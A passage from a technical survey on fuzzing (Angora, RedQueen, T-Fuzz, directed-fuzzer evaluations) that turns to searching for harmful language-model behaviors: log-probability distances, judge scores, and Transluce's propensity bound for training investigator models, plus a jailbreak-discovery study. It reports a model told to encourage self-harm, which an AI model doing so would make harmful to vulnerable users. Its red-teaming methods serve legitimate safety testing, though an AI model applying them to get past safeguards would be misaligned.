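Angora then estimates the gradient by changing each variable slightly and rerunning the program. Suppose the seed has i = 3 and j = 10, so f = 20 − 9 = 11. Raising i to 4 gives f = 4, a drop of 7. Raising j to 11 gives f = 13, a rise of 2. Moving against these slopes with a step size of 1 changes i to 10 and j to 8. This gives f = 16 − 100 = −84, and the program takes the branch. The search needs four runs after the taint tracking. The same method can find an input x that matches a four-byte magic number c, because |x − c| shrinks steadily as x approaches c.

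Angora doesn't need the formula for f, since it only runs the program and reads off the value. Chen and Chen's example is a condition that approximates a logarithm with a long polynomial. A solver would have difficulty with the polynomial, but descent is easy because the function always rises. The method works less well on functions with many dips. If it reaches a low point that doesn't satisfy the condition, it has to start again from a random value.

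Chen and Chen tested Angora on LAVA-M, a benchmark in which researchers planted bugs in four small Unix utilities. The largest, *who*, had 2,136 listed bugs. Angora found 1,541 bugs in 45 minutes, including 98 that the benchmark's creators had planted but couldn't trigger. In five hours, AFL found 1 and a tool based on symbolic execution found 18. LAVA-M suits this kind of fuzzer unusually well because its bugs are behind magic-number comparisons. On unmodified programs the gap was smaller but still large. In five hours of testing *objdump*, a tool for inspecting compiled programs, Angora found 40 distinct crashes and AFL found 4.

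### Copying the expected value

*REDQUEEN* (Aschermann et al., 2019) relies on the simpler observation that programs often compare part of the input, nearly unchanged, with an expected value. A fuzzer that monitors the comparison can read both values and copy the expected one into the input.

In the RedQueen paper's example, the input is "TestSeedInput" and the program checks whether the first eight bytes are "MAGICHDR". RedQueen runs the program on this input once and records the values in every comparison. One comparison has "TestSeed" on one side and "MAGICHDR" on the other, so RedQueen finds "TestSeed" in the input and replaces it with "MAGICHDR". (The processor holds both values with their bytes in reverse order, so RedQueen tries this and other common encodings.) RedQueen also tries the values one above and one below, in case the program tests for "greater than" or "less than". Beforehand,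 it fills the input with random bytes where it can, so that a value in a comparison is unlikely to match the input in several places. Some of the guesses are wrong, but checking each one takes only one run.

RedQueen passes the check in a handful of runs, where random guessing would have taken over 100 million years, and it needs no formula, gradient, or source code. On LAVA-M, it found all but two of the 2,265 listed bugs, plus 335 unlisted ones. AFL++, a community-maintained successor to AFL, includes RedQueen's method as CMPLOG.

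Another simple method is to rewrite the program so that it compares one byte at a time. This makes a magic number as easy to match as the nested checks in the "bad!" program. A fuzzer that tries every value for each byte in turn needs at most 1,024 guesses for four bytes. LAF-Intel does this rewriting, but it needs the source code.

Copying fails when the program transforms the input too much before comparing it. Chen and Chen note that some LAVA-M bugs are guarded by values computed from the input, and that earlier fuzzers that could only copy magic numbers failed on these, while Angora could still use gradient descent.

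### Checksums, and removing the check

Peng and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a compressed file format. A file must begin with the letters "SECO", followed by a table of 95 characters, all different and all from a range that contains exactly 95. The compressed data comes next, then a four-byte checksum. A checksum is a number that a program computes from some data and stores with it, so that a later reader can detect damage. The program that reads these files has a bug in its decompression code, which runs only if the opening letters, the table and the checksum are all correct.

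The odds of meeting a condition at random are a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. Fewer than one in 10⁸⁰ random 95-byte strings would be a valid table, while a random four-byte checksum is right once in 4.3 billion tries. Yet a tool like Driller can quickly get past the header and the table, and it fails on the checksum. Each rule about the table involves only one or two characters, whereas the checksum depends on every byte of the data through a long series of operations, which makes the formula too complex for current solvers.

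Cryptographic hashes are harder still, because they are designed to make it impractical to find an input that produces a given output. Changing one bit of the input unpredictably changes about half the bits of the output, so gradient descent has no useful slope to follow either.

Often, though, the file itself contains the checksum, so the fuzzer can choose the data first and fill in the matching value without reversing anything. RedQueen does this by disabling the check while it fuzzes. When an input reaches new code, RedQueen reads the checksum the program computed, copies it into the file, and confirms that the repaired file passes the original check. If one checksum covers another, RedQueen has to fix the inner one first. But if the expected value is a constant in the program, such as the stored hash of a password, the file has no field to fill in, and these methods would find the password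 only by guessing.

T-Fuzz, a fuzzer built by Peng and colleagues, changes the program first and later looks for an input that works on the original. When it gets stuck, it lists the checks that inputs have reached but that have always had the same result. It then makes copies of the program with some of these checks reversed and fuzzes the copies. In the compression example, inputs with a wrong checksum reach the decompression code in the copies and crash it.

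Such a crash may not be possible in the original program. Removing a check on a file's first letters is usually harmless, but removing a check on a message's length can create a bug that the check prevented. T-Fuzz therefore uses symbolic execution to test whether some input could pass the original checks and still cause the crash. This is slow, but T-Fuzz only does it for crashes, not for every check that blocks the fuzzer.

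T-Fuzz found bugs in 166 of the 296 contest programs, 45 more than Driller. In tests where the right answer was known, its filter discarded between 6 and 30 percent of the real bugs. When the removed check is too hard for a solver, a person has to decide whether the bug is real. Aschermann and colleagues object that T-Fuzz starts a new fuzzing process for each obstacle and doesn't remove false leads along the way, so the number of processes working on dead ends can keep growing.

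### Conditions and seeds written by language models

Some necessary conditions don't appear as a check in the code. *Locus* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in libpng, a library that reads PNG images. A PNG file is a series of chunks, and the bug can occur only if one of them is an optional color palette. The library reads chunks in a loop, with one branch for each type, and all those branches are equally far from the target. A distance-based fuzzer therefore doesn't favor files with a palette.

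Locus has a language model read the code and write the missing condition as a new check. In this case, the model first placed the check just before the faulty function, where it was nearly redundant, then moved it earlier in later rounds. The PNG standard requires the palette to come before the image data, so the final check stops the program if it reaches the image data without having seen a palette. With this three-line change, AFLGo triggered the bug eight times as fast.

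An incorrect check could stop runs that would have triggered the bug. Locus uses KLEE to search for a counterexample, a run that violates the new condition φ and still triggers the bug. If KLEE finds one, the model must try again. A correct φ is a relaxation of the bug's own condition ψ, meaning that φ is true whenever ψ is. With unvalidated conditions, the directed fuzzer SelectFuzz failed to find three of five test bugs within 24 hours, though it could find all of them without help. One of the three took about 16 hours without Locus and a little over 2 hours with validated conditions. Path explosion can keep KLEE from checking every path, so failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that φ is correct.

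Zhu, Yu and colleagues report an average speedup of 41.6 times, at a cost of $0.72 per bug, across eight fuzzers on Magma, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in widely used software. A few very large speedups dominate that average. SelectFuzz has the largest mean speedup, 214 times, but its median speedup over the same bugs is 2.9 times.

*SEEDSMITH* (Zhu, Gritti and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write the seeds. One model explores the code to learn what the target requires. A second writes a short Python program that builds suitable files, and revises it up to ten times based on what happens when the target program reads those files. In one case, a PDF viewer reserved an empty slot for each stroke of a drawing, filled only the slots whose entries were lists of coordinates, and later used every slot without checking it. SeedSmith produced a file with one valid stroke followed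 by a plain number, which left an empty slot and crashed the viewer.

On 23 Magma bugs, SeedSmith's seeds made fuzzers 11.5 (AFL++) to 14.7 (AFLGo) times as fast by geometric mean. Five of the bugs needed no fuzzing because a generated seed caused the crash directly, and Zhu, Gritti and colleagues count each of these as taking one second. Without those five, the mean speedup for AFL++ falls below 1.2 times. Results were similar on ARVO, a collection of bugs from OSS-Fuzz, where the new seeds led to 16 crashes, out of 115 targets, that the fuzzers never found with the default seeds. On bugs that a fuzzer could find with either set of seeds, the speedup was 1.5 to 1.7 times and not statistically significant. Little search remains when the model correctly identifies what a bug requires, but otherwise its seeds help the fuzzer only modestly. Generating seeds takes an average of 11 minutes and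 $5.28 per target, which is little compared with a day of fuzzing.

*PBFuzz* (2025) also has a language model extract the conditions from the code, but it satisfies them with property-based testing, which generates many inputs that all follow a stated structure. It triggered 57 Magma vulnerabilities, more than any other tool in its comparison.

Results for the same tool can differ sharply between studies. When Zhu, Gritti and colleagues ran Locus with AFL++ on eight Magma bugs, the combination was slower than AFL++ alone on five of them. Zhu, Yu and colleagues had reported that Locus cut the time for one bug in an image library from 43 minutes to 11, but in the later test Locus increased it from 3.3 hours to 12.9. The two groups used different hardware and possibly different starting seeds, but neither group explains why the effect reversed.

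## How much does aiming at a target help in software testing?

Papers that introduce directed fuzzers usually report large speedups. Two groups have since retested several of these fuzzers under stricter conditions. One found that small choices in the experiment can reverse their ranking, and the other found that a good undirected fuzzer did better overall.

### The original results

Böhme and colleagues first tried AFLGo on Heartbleed. It exposed the bug in 19 minutes on average over 30 runs, while Katch, which solves path constraints, hadn't found it after a day in its single run. This is good evidence that fast random mutation can beat slow exact reasoning, but it shows little about how much aiming helped, because the comparison didn't include an undirected fuzzer. Aiming probably played only a small part, since AFLGo was set to become greedy after 20 hours, and 19 minutes in, its formula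 gives the nearest seed just 1.4 times the weight of the farthest.

They also aimed AFLGo and Katch at recently changed code in two packages of Unix utilities. Of 810 changed blocks that the existing tests didn't cover, AFLGo reached 223 and Katch 198, although Katch had four processor cores and AFLGo had one. Only 139 blocks were reached by both. Together the tools reached 282, which is 42 percent more than Katch alone and 26 percent more than AFLGo alone. According to Böhme and colleagues, the overlap is small because Katch's solver can get through narrow conditions, while AFLGo's fuzzer can quickly try many routes.

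The more direct test of aiming compares AFLGo with AFL, the undirected fuzzer it extends. On three bugs in LibPNG, AFLGo was 2.8, 4.5 and 10.7 times as fast as AFL. On seven bugs in Binutils, a collection of tools for compiled programs, it was between 0.64 and 2.25 times as fast, and AFL was faster on two. The largest speedup is hard to attribute to the power schedule. AFLGo found that bug in 26 seconds on average, compared with four and a half minutes for AFL, but AFLGo was set to become greedy only after seven hours. At 26 seconds, the nearest seed's weight was only 2 percent above the farthest seed's.

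AFLGo also found 26 new bugs when aimed at recent changes in seven projects that OSS-Fuzz tests. In one case the target was a fix for a known vulnerability in a Flash library, and AFLGo produced an input that crashed the repaired version in the same place.

### How the setup changes the ranking

A typical experiment aims several fuzzers at a known bug and measures how long each takes to trigger it. In *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAFL, examined how much the result depends on details that papers often leave out. They ran each of five directed fuzzers 160 times on each of 12 bugs, for up to 24 hours per run, using 30 years of processor time.

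The table gives median times in seconds for two of the bugs. The first bug's entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities covers two faulty lines in the same function, and a researcher could reasonably aim at either. The second bug writes past the end of a buffer and can crash the program at several lines, but the original report lists only one.

| Fuzzer | Bug 1, aimed at first line | Bug 1, aimed at second line | Bug 2, only the reported crash line counts | Bug 2, all its crash lines count |
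|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFLGo | 373 | 332 | 1,418 | 159 |
| Beacon | 333 | 499 | 1,069 | 155 |
| WindRanger | 2,460 | 339 | 487 | 155 |
| SelectFuzz | 432 | 581 | 1,777 | 200 |
| DAFL | 787 | 149 | 1,218 | 93 |

On one bug, the directed fuzzer DAFL rises from fourth place to first when the target moves by a few lines. On a second bug, it rises from third to first when the researchers count every crash the bug causes.

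Deciding whether a crash came from the intended bug is called crash triage. A common method is to rerun the crashing input on a patched version of the program and count a success if the crash disappears. But for one bug, the developers' first patch was incomplete. Judged by that patch, the fuzzer DAFL looked best, with 63 successes in 160 runs against at most 16 for any other fuzzer. Judged by the complete patch, the other four fuzzers succeeded in at least 158 runs each, and DAFL in 71.

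Preparation time matters too. AFLGo and Beacon each needed about four minutes of fuzzing to find one bug in a small utility, but Beacon took 77 minutes to analyze the program beforehand, while AFLGo took less than four. On a different program, Beacon's analysis took ten seconds and AFLGo's took more than five minutes. Most of the 14 papers that Kim and colleagues surveyed left analysis time out of their comparisons.

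Half of those papers used ten or fewer runs per experiment. To test whether that is enough, Kim and colleagues took a fairly easy bug, on which no run had timed out, and divided their 160 runs into batches of 10 or 20. The ranking of AFLGo, Beacon and SelectFuzz changed from batch to batch. They recommend more than 20 runs.

### Directed fuzzing on a modern base

Most directed fuzzers build on AFL or AFLGo, neither of which has had a significant update in years, while undirected fuzzers have become much faster. *LIBAFLGO* (Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues) therefore rebuilds the aiming methods of AFLGo, Hawkeye and DAFL on top of LibAFL, a modern library for building fuzzers. The paper compares these versions with plain LibAFL and also tests Beacon in its original form.

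Geretto and colleagues used the Magma benchmark. *The Impact of Magma* (2026) describes how its creators carried known bugs forward into newer versions of the programs, starting with 118 bugs in seven projects. Each bug comes with a check that records when an input triggers it, which avoids the problems with crash triage. Geretto and colleagues tested 40 pairings of a bug with a program that could reach it, with 16 runs of 24 hours each, and included the time needed to build the program.

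AFLGo's method was significantly faster than plain LibAFL on one pairing and significantly slower on six. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results among the 31 pairings where the difference could be estimated. Three of the six losses disappear if build time is left out, because LibAFL finds those bugs within minutes or seconds. AFLGo's method still did better than the newer ones. It beat Hawkeye's on nine pairings and lost on two. It beat DAFL's on five and lost on three, all in a small audio library that takes about a minute to build.

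Several things explain why the gains vanished on a faster base:

- The older fuzzers use a fork server, which makes a fresh copy of the program for every input. LibAFL can run the code in a loop inside a single process, which is much faster, so any fixed cost per run weighs more heavily. Suppose a run takes 1 millisecond with a fork server and 0.1 milliseconds without one, and measuring distance adds 0.05 milliseconds. If aiming reduces the number of runs by 30 percent, the total time falls by about 27 percent with the fork server, but rises by 5 percent without it.
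- LibAFL already includes RedQueen's trick of copying expected values into the input, and a method that learns which kinds of mutation are most productive. If these get the fuzzer past a difficult check, aiming at that check saves nothing and still costs time.
- Faster fuzzing makes long preparation harder to recover. LibAFL found one bug in the SQLite database in three minutes. Hawkeye's method took 2.2 hours, nearly all of it spent on the build. For OpenSSL, the build took 14 seconds with LibAFL, 52 seconds with AFLGo's method, two hours with Hawkeye's and more than 35 hours with Beacon.
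- Beacon stops runs that can't reach the target. A run that stops halfway skips its own cleanup, so the next input can't safely use the same process. Beacon therefore needs the slower fork server, and it lost more speed this way than it gained by stopping runs early.

Aiming sometimes helped a lot. LibAFL took a median of 20 hours to find one bug in the PDF library Poppler. DAFL's method found it in every run, with a median of 14 minutes, almost all of it build time. But on another bug in the same library, DAFL's method took 24 hours and LibAFL took 15 minutes. A tester who doesn't yet know the bug can't easily tell whether aiming will help.

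Geretto and colleagues chose their bugs in a way that may favor LibAFL. They ran LibAFL on each program ten times, for a week each time, and kept only the bugs it found. They argue that this is fair because directed fuzzers only change the order of the search, so an undirected fuzzer would eventually reach the same code. But this leaves out any bug that a directed fuzzer could find in a day and LibAFL would miss in a week. They also had to approximate part of DAFL's analysis, which may have hurt DAFL's results.

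Newer work hasn't settled the question. *AFLGopher* (2025) reports that a fuzzer that predicts which branches an input can feasibly take significantly outperformed leading directed fuzzers. That result is weaker than it would have been in 2017, because a fuzzer can now beat other directed fuzzers and still lose to LibAFL. In *Directed or Undirected*, Huang and Lemieux (2024) proposed testing fuzzers in ten-minute runs on a program with a single new bug, starting from seeds that already cover most of what undirected fuzzing can reach. These conditions seem well suited to directed fuzzing, and they resemble those of a developer checking a change before accepting it.

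### What the best possible search could achieve

Shah, She and colleagues (2022), in *MC2*, approached the question from theory. They asked how many queries any directed fuzzer must make if there are N possible inputs. (In their paper, an "oracle" is whatever answers the fuzzer's queries about inputs, not just a detector of failures.)

If the oracle shows only whether a given input reached the target, each failure rules out one input, so searching N possible inputs takes on the order of N queries in the worst case. If the oracle can also show which of two regions of the input space contains more inputs that reach the target, the fuzzer can repeatedly split the space in half and keep the better half, which takes log₂ N queries. Finding a four-byte magic number then takes 32 queries instead of as many as 4.3 billion, and finding a thousand-byte file takes 8,000.

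No fuzzer can improve on this by more than a constant factor if each answer carries a fixed amount of information. An answer of c bits has at most 2ᶜ possible values, so in the worst case it leaves at least 1/2ᶜ of the candidates. The search therefore needs at least (log₂ N)/c queries to narrow N candidates to one.

A real oracle will sometimes choose the wrong region. If it errs with probability p, and p is below 1/2, the expected number of queries is on the order of

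log N / (1/2 − p)².

By this formula, an oracle that is wrong a quarter of the time requires four times as many queries as a perfect one. An oracle that is wrong 45 percent of the time requires 100 times as many, and if it is wrong half the time (p = 1/2), its answers give no information.

Ordinary binary search would fail here because one wrong answer would permanently discard the right region. MC2, the fuzzer that Shah and colleagues built, instead weights each region by how likely it is to contain a solution. If p is 0.25 and the two halves start with equal weight, an answer favoring the left half changes the weights to 0.75 and 0.25. The next comparison splits the space near the point with half the total weight on each side. If an answer was wrong, later answers can shift the weight back.

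The hard part is building the oracle. Counting exactly how many inputs in a region reach the target is at least as hard as solving the path constraints, so MC2 estimates the count:

1. It picks a path to the target and runs the program on five random inputs from each region.
2. During these runs, it forces every branch to follow the chosen path, whatever the input. This lets it observe conditions deep in the program that almost no random input would reach.
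3. For each condition on the path, it records the share of inputs that satisfied it. If none did, it looks at how far the values were from satisfying it and uses Chebyshev's inequality to put an upper limit on the share. For a condition that requires a value of 0 or less, the limit is variance / (variance + mean²). If the values in one region have a mean of 100 and a variance of 400, the limit is about 4 percent. With the same variance and a mean of 20, it is 50 percent, so the second region looks more promising.
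4. It multiplies the smallest share on the path by the size of the region.

The smallest share is only an upper limit on the true count, because an input must satisfy all the conditions at once. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate for arbitrary programs. They set p to 0.01 because the error in an average falls quickly as the number of samples grows, but an accurate average doesn't guarantee that MC2 picks the right region. With a cryptographic hash, for example, the values in both regions would look random, and p would be close to 1/2. The theorem shows how much a good comparison of regions would help, but not that a program's behavior contains the information needed to make one.

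MC2 still did much better than AFLGo in experiments. In 20 runs of six hours on Magma, MC2 found 28 bugs and AFLGo found 12. Shah and colleagues report an average speedup of 134 times and a median of 38. The average depends heavily on timeouts, because the 16 bugs that AFLGo never found each count as taking it six hours. MC2 found one of these in 13 seconds, which counts as a speedup of 1,661 times. Without that bug, the average falls to about 77. On the 12 bugs that both fuzzers found, the median speedup is about 13.

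Geretto and colleagues didn't test MC2 because it forces branches, which leaves the program in abnormal states and rules out running inputs in a single process. The two studies used different setups, so comparing their results gives only a rough idea of how MC2 would do against LibAFL. LibAFL took a median of 12 minutes to find the bug that MC2 found in 13 seconds, which would reduce MC2's speedup from 1,661 times to about 55 times. But MC2 triggered another bug, in a PDF library, in under two minutes, and LibAFL never found it. MC2 may well be better than LibAFL at some targets, and a direct comparison would be worth running.

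### Comparing searches fairly

These studies suggest some rules for testing any directed search, including a search for prompts. The first is to compare it with the strongest undirected search available, built from the same components wherever possible. Beating an older directed method isn't enough, because the improvement may come from better components rather than from aiming.

Both searches should also have the same total budget, including preparation. For a prompt search, that budget should count any training and all calls to the target model, the judge and any model that writes prompts. The number of targets matters because most directed fuzzers need a new build for each one, while one undirected run can look for many bugs at once. A directed search that is twice as fast on each of ten targets may still take longer in total than a single undirected search for all ten.

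Timeouts need care because they are censored data, meaning the experimenter knows only that the search would have taken longer than the limit. Suppose six of ten runs find a bug after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 hours, and the other four stop at 24 hours. Dropping those four gives an average of 5.3 hours, which is far too low. Counting them as 24 hours gives 12.8, but that figure depends on the chosen limit. The median is safer because it doesn't depend on how long the four unfinished runs would have taken. In this example, half of the runs had succeeded by 8 hours. If fewer than half succeed, the experimenter can report the success rate and say that the median is above the limit.

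Geretto and colleagues recommend methods from survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The Kaplan–Meier estimator produces a curve of the share of runs still searching at each time, even when some runs stopped early for unrelated reasons. The log-rank test checks whether two of these curves differ.

The choice of statistical test can change the conclusion. On one bug in a Flash converter, Kim and colleagues measured a median time of 703 seconds for DAFL and 1,066 for AFLGo, but DAFL timed out in 17 of 160 runs and AFLGo in only one. The widely used Mann–Whitney test, with timeouts entered as 24 hours, favored DAFL (p = 0.014), while the log-rank test showed no significant difference (p > 0.5). This is partly because the Mann–Whitney test reflects which fuzzer would more often be faster when one run of each is compared, while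 the log-rank test gives more weight to very long runs. DAFL was usually faster but more likely to get stuck, and a single p-value can't show both, so Kim and colleagues recommend also plotting the times of all the runs.

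## What can serve as distance to a behavior in a language model?

A dense transformer, the standard design for a language model, passes every token through the same fixed stack of layers. It has no branches, so there is no graph on which to count steps to a behavior. Any substitute for distance therefore has to come from the numbers inside the model, the probabilities it computes, or the text it produces.

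### Counting active neurons

Researchers first tried to adapt coverage to neural networks. A neuron is a unit in a layer that outputs one number, its activation. DeepXplore, a testing tool published by Pei and colleagues in 2017, introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeded some threshold on at least one test input. The idea was that a neuron that never becomes active, like a line of code that never runs, could hide a fault. TensorFuzz, presented by Odena and Goodfellow in 2018, kept the greybox loop and treated an input as new if its activations were far enough from those of every earlier input.

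In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues deliberately raised neuron coverage when generating tests for image-processing networks, to check whether higher coverage made the tests better. Tests with higher coverage detected fewer defects, used less natural inputs and produced a less balanced set of predictions.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, asked whether coverage works any better on transformer language models. They took 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly and made small changes to the text, only some of which made the model's answer wrong. In one example, where the model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, a typo in "medicine" changed the answer but a typo in "How" did not. If coverage tracks failures, the changes that cause errors should add much more coverage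 than the harmless ones.

The table gives the results for decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, with full coverage equal to 1.

| What the criterion measures | Added by harmless changes | Added by changes that caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons active above a threshold of 0.75 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| Share of 100 intervals in each neuron's usual range that some input reached | 0.038 | 0.042 |
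| Activations outside the range seen in training | 0.216 | 0.221 |
| Joint variation of the neurons in each layer | −0.019 | −0.013 |

The promising result in the first row was not repeated on the two other types of transformer, where the same criterion gave 0.024 against 0.026 and 0.028 against 0.030. Averaged over all criteria and model types, errors added only about 0.3 percentage points more coverage than harmless changes did. Several of the differences were statistically significant, so there is probably some signal, but nearly all the new coverage came from the inputs being new and not from their causing errors. The criterion in the last row can fall when a tester adds inputs, because inputs similar to the existing ones reduce the average variation.

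Coverage can also be nearly complete before further testing starts. At a threshold of 0.5, the 5,000 ordinary inputs activated 99.9 percent of the neurons in BERT, an older language model, leaving almost none for further tests to activate. When Ren and colleagues used neuron-level coverage to guide the generation of new inputs, the number that caused errors rose by only 3 to 5 percent.

Coverage did rise with the variety of inputs in most of their tests, so it may help keep a search from repeating itself. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, and they averaged activations over all tokens in an input, which could hide a signal at a single token. A better coverage criterion may exist, but no form of coverage would measure how close an input came to the target.

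### The probability of a target text

If the tester can write out a response y that would count as a hit, the model itself supplies a distance to it:

D(x) = −ln p(y | x) = −ln p(y₁ | x) − ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The distance is measured in nats. A response that the model is certain to give is 0 nats away, and each tenfold drop in probability adds about 2.3 nats.

Suppose the target text has ten tokens. After one prompt, the model gives each token a probability of 0.1, so the whole text has a probability of one in ten billion and a distance, measured as negative log-probability, of 23 nats. After another prompt, each token has a probability of 0.5, so the text has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and a distance of 6.9 nats. A tester who drew 300 responses to each prompt would almost certainly get no hits from the first and would have about a 75 percent chance of getting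 none from the second. Counting hits would therefore usually not distinguish the prompts, although the second is about ten million times as likely to produce the target. Log-probability distinguishes them even without a hit, much as Angora's measure distinguishes an input that narrowly fails a numerical check from one that fails it badly.

The individual terms can be more informative than the total. If the first of ten tokens has a probability of 0.001 and the other nine have 0.99 each, the distance is 7.0 nats, almost the same as for ten tokens at 0.5 each. But in the first case, nearly all the distance comes from the first token, and once the model has produced it, the rest follows 91 percent of the time. A search could use this information in much the same way that a fuzzer uses information about which check an input failed.

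Measuring this distance takes little compute because a model can score all the tokens of an existing text in a single pass, whereas it generates text one token at a time. The measurement requires access to the model's probabilities.

The main weakness of D(x) is that it measures the distance to only one wording. For example, prompt A might give the target sentence a probability of 1 in 10,000 and never lead to the behavior in any other form. Prompt B might give the target sentence and 10,000 other wordings of the same behavior a probability of 1 in 100,000 each. Prompt A would be closer by this measure, at 9.2 nats against 11.5, but prompt B would produce the behavior in about 10 percent of responses, a thousand times as often as prompt A.

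The absolute value also means little for longer texts. Skapars and Manino recorded the probabilities that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave to the tokens of its own responses. With ordinary sampling, where the tester kept the best of several conversations, the geometric mean was 27.5 percent per token, or about 1.3 nats. At that rate, a response of 100 tokens is about 130 nats away from the prompt that produced it. This doesn't mean the behavior in the response is rare, since the model could have expressed the same thing in countless other ways. The measure is mainly useful for comparing prompts against the same short text.

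### A judge's graded score

A judge avoids the problem of wording because it reads whatever the model wrote. It can give a grade rather than a yes or no, for example from 0 for no sign of the behavior to 10 for a clear and severe case. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present an open-source tool that generates test scenarios for a behavior and uses such grades to measure how often it occurs and how severe it is. They report that the tool's scores correlate strongly with their own labels.

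Bloom doesn't use the scores to improve its prompts. Skapars and Manino added this step by giving the model that writes the tester's messages the scores of earlier conversations, which it uses to revise its strategy. To discourage trivial solutions, they also told the judge to give a conversation a lower score if those messages directly instructed the target model to show the behavior.

Theirs is one of the few comparisons of a judge's score and token probabilities as guides for the search. They tried to get Qwen3.5-4B to encourage self-harm, and the methods in this table used about the same amount of compute.

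| How the search chose the tester's messages | Average judge score, as a percentage |
|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, keeping the best conversation | 51.0 |
| Revision in light of the judge's scores | 66.2 |
| Small edits scored by the model's token probabilities (two methods) | 31.7 and 33.5 |

Guiding the search by the judge's score worked better here than guiding it by the probabilities, which did worse than no guidance. But the probability-based methods changed a few tokens at a time, while the judge-based one rewrote whole messages, and this difference may explain the result. The final measure was also the judge's score, which favors the search guided by that judge.

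Scoring with a judge is slow by a fuzzer's standards because each score requires a complete response and then a run of the judge model. On a workstation with two graphics processors, Skapars and Manino needed about 50 minutes for 800 conversations of three turns each, or about one every four seconds, while a conventional fuzzer can run thousands of inputs a second. Sampling noise also increases the number of responses needed. A tester needs about 2,300 responses to each of two prompts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 1 percent hit rate and a 2 percent hit rate at the usual 5 percent significance level.

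The average score also mixes up how severe a behavior is with how often it happens. A prompt whose responses always score 2 out of 10 has the same average as one whose responses score 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, though the first may never produce a real instance of the behavior. A tester who wants real instances should therefore look at the spread of scores or the share above a threshold. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model was close to doing something worse. A response can score 2 for discussing a subject that the behavior involves, just as an input can reach a block near the target from which no path leads to it.

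For very rare behaviors, the score gives no direction. If a hundred prompts lead to the same harmless answer, they all score 0, and the score doesn't distinguish the prompt that nearly worked from the others.

### The propensity bound

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, developed a distance for this situation called the propensity bound, or PRBO. Chowdhury, a Transluce researcher, announced it in June 2025 as a "variational lower bound" on the probability that a model shows a given behavior. The bound combines the judge's score with token probabilities. The tester draws responses from a second model, called a proposal model, that shows the behavior more readily, and corrects for how much less likely those responses are under the model being tested.

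Let p(y | x) be the probability of response y to prompt x under the model being tested, and q(y | x) its probability under the proposal model. Let r(y) be a nonnegative score, for example from 0 (no sign of the behavior) to 1 (a full instance). The tester wants the average score E_p[r(y)], where the subscript shows which model produces the responses. The bound follows in three steps.

1. Multiply and divide by q. The average is the sum of p(y | x) · r(y) over all responses, so it equals the sum of q(y | x) · [r(y) · p(y | x) / q(y | x)]. This is an average over responses from the proposal model: E_p[r] = E_q[r · p/q].
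2. Take logarithms: ln E_p[r] = ln E_q[r · p/q].
3. Apply Jensen's inequality. The logarithm curves downward, so the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 1 and 100, for instance, the logarithm of the average is 3.9 and the average of the logarithms is 2.3.

The result is

ln E_p[r(y)] ≥ E_q[ln r(y) + ln p(y | x) − ln q(y | x)].

The first term on the right is higher for responses that show the behavior. The other two terms make up the correction, which lowers the value when a response is more likely under the proposal model than under the model being tested. If the proposal model never produces some of the responses that show the behavior, the right-hand side can only get smaller, so the bound still holds.

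Suppose that only two responses to a prompt show the behavior, both with a score of 1, and that the model gives them with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001. The true rate is 0.0011. If the proposal model produces each of them half the time, the ratios p/q are 0.002 and 0.0002. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 0.00063, a valid bound that is a little over half the true rate. If the proposal model instead produces the first response ten times as often as the second, both ratios are 0.0011 and the bound is exact. In general, the bound is tight only when q is proportional to r · p, as *Iterative Self-Incentivization Empowers Large Language Models as Agentic Searchers* (2025) notes for the same type of inequality, so the ideal proposal model would answer as the tested model does when it shows the behavior.

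Transluce uses the bound to train investigators, language models that write prompts, by reinforcement learning. The investigator receives a reward for each prompt and becomes more likely to write prompts like those that received the highest rewards. Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that with very rare behaviors this reward is too sparse to learn from. If prompts elicit the behavior once in 100,000 responses, more than 99.9 percent of batches of 64 responses will not contain it, so every prompt in those batches gets the same reward. With a good proposal model, nearly every response shows the behavior, and the rewards differ because the correction term varies from prompt to prompt. If one prompt makes the behavior ten times as likely as another and the bound is equally tight for both, their rewards differ by 2.3 nats, even though the tester may never see the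 unmodified model show the behavior during training.

According to Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the investigators worked on open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 families. They had to use realistic prompts in ordinary language, and they uncovered previously unknown behaviors, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-looking prompts. In the case Schwettmann describes, the investigator wrote as an anxious and depressed user asking for advice, and a Qwen model told the user to cut their own skin. This is good evidence that the search can find things nobody wrote down in advance, at least within a behavior someone specified. It doesn't show how much of the success is due to the bound.

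Another group, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, later tested PRBO in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) on behaviors that developers train models to refuse. They compared it with ordinary judge scores and with their own method, which trains an investigator on progressively harder targets. When they trained a separate investigator for each behavior, PRBO averaged 10 percent success on one of the twelve combinations of behavior and target, and almost nothing on the rest. Their own method did better on all twelve.

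The ranking changed when they trained each investigator on eight behaviors together and tested it on 39 others:

| Reward during training | Success on unseen behaviors, Gemma target | Success on unseen behaviors, gpt-oss target |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| PRBO | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| Judge's score on progressively harder targets | 44.2% | 54.3% |

PRBO came first on both models, but on the second it led the plain judge's score by only about six points. Burzyński and colleagues think that a group of related behaviors can form a natural curriculum, in which success on the easy ones helps the investigator with the hard ones, and that this would reduce the need for a smoother reward. One recurring problem in the single-behavior runs was that the investigator refused to write prompts, and these refusals are weak evidence about whether the bound measures distance well.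 The team also used a different kind of proposal model from Transluce's and did only three training runs per setting.

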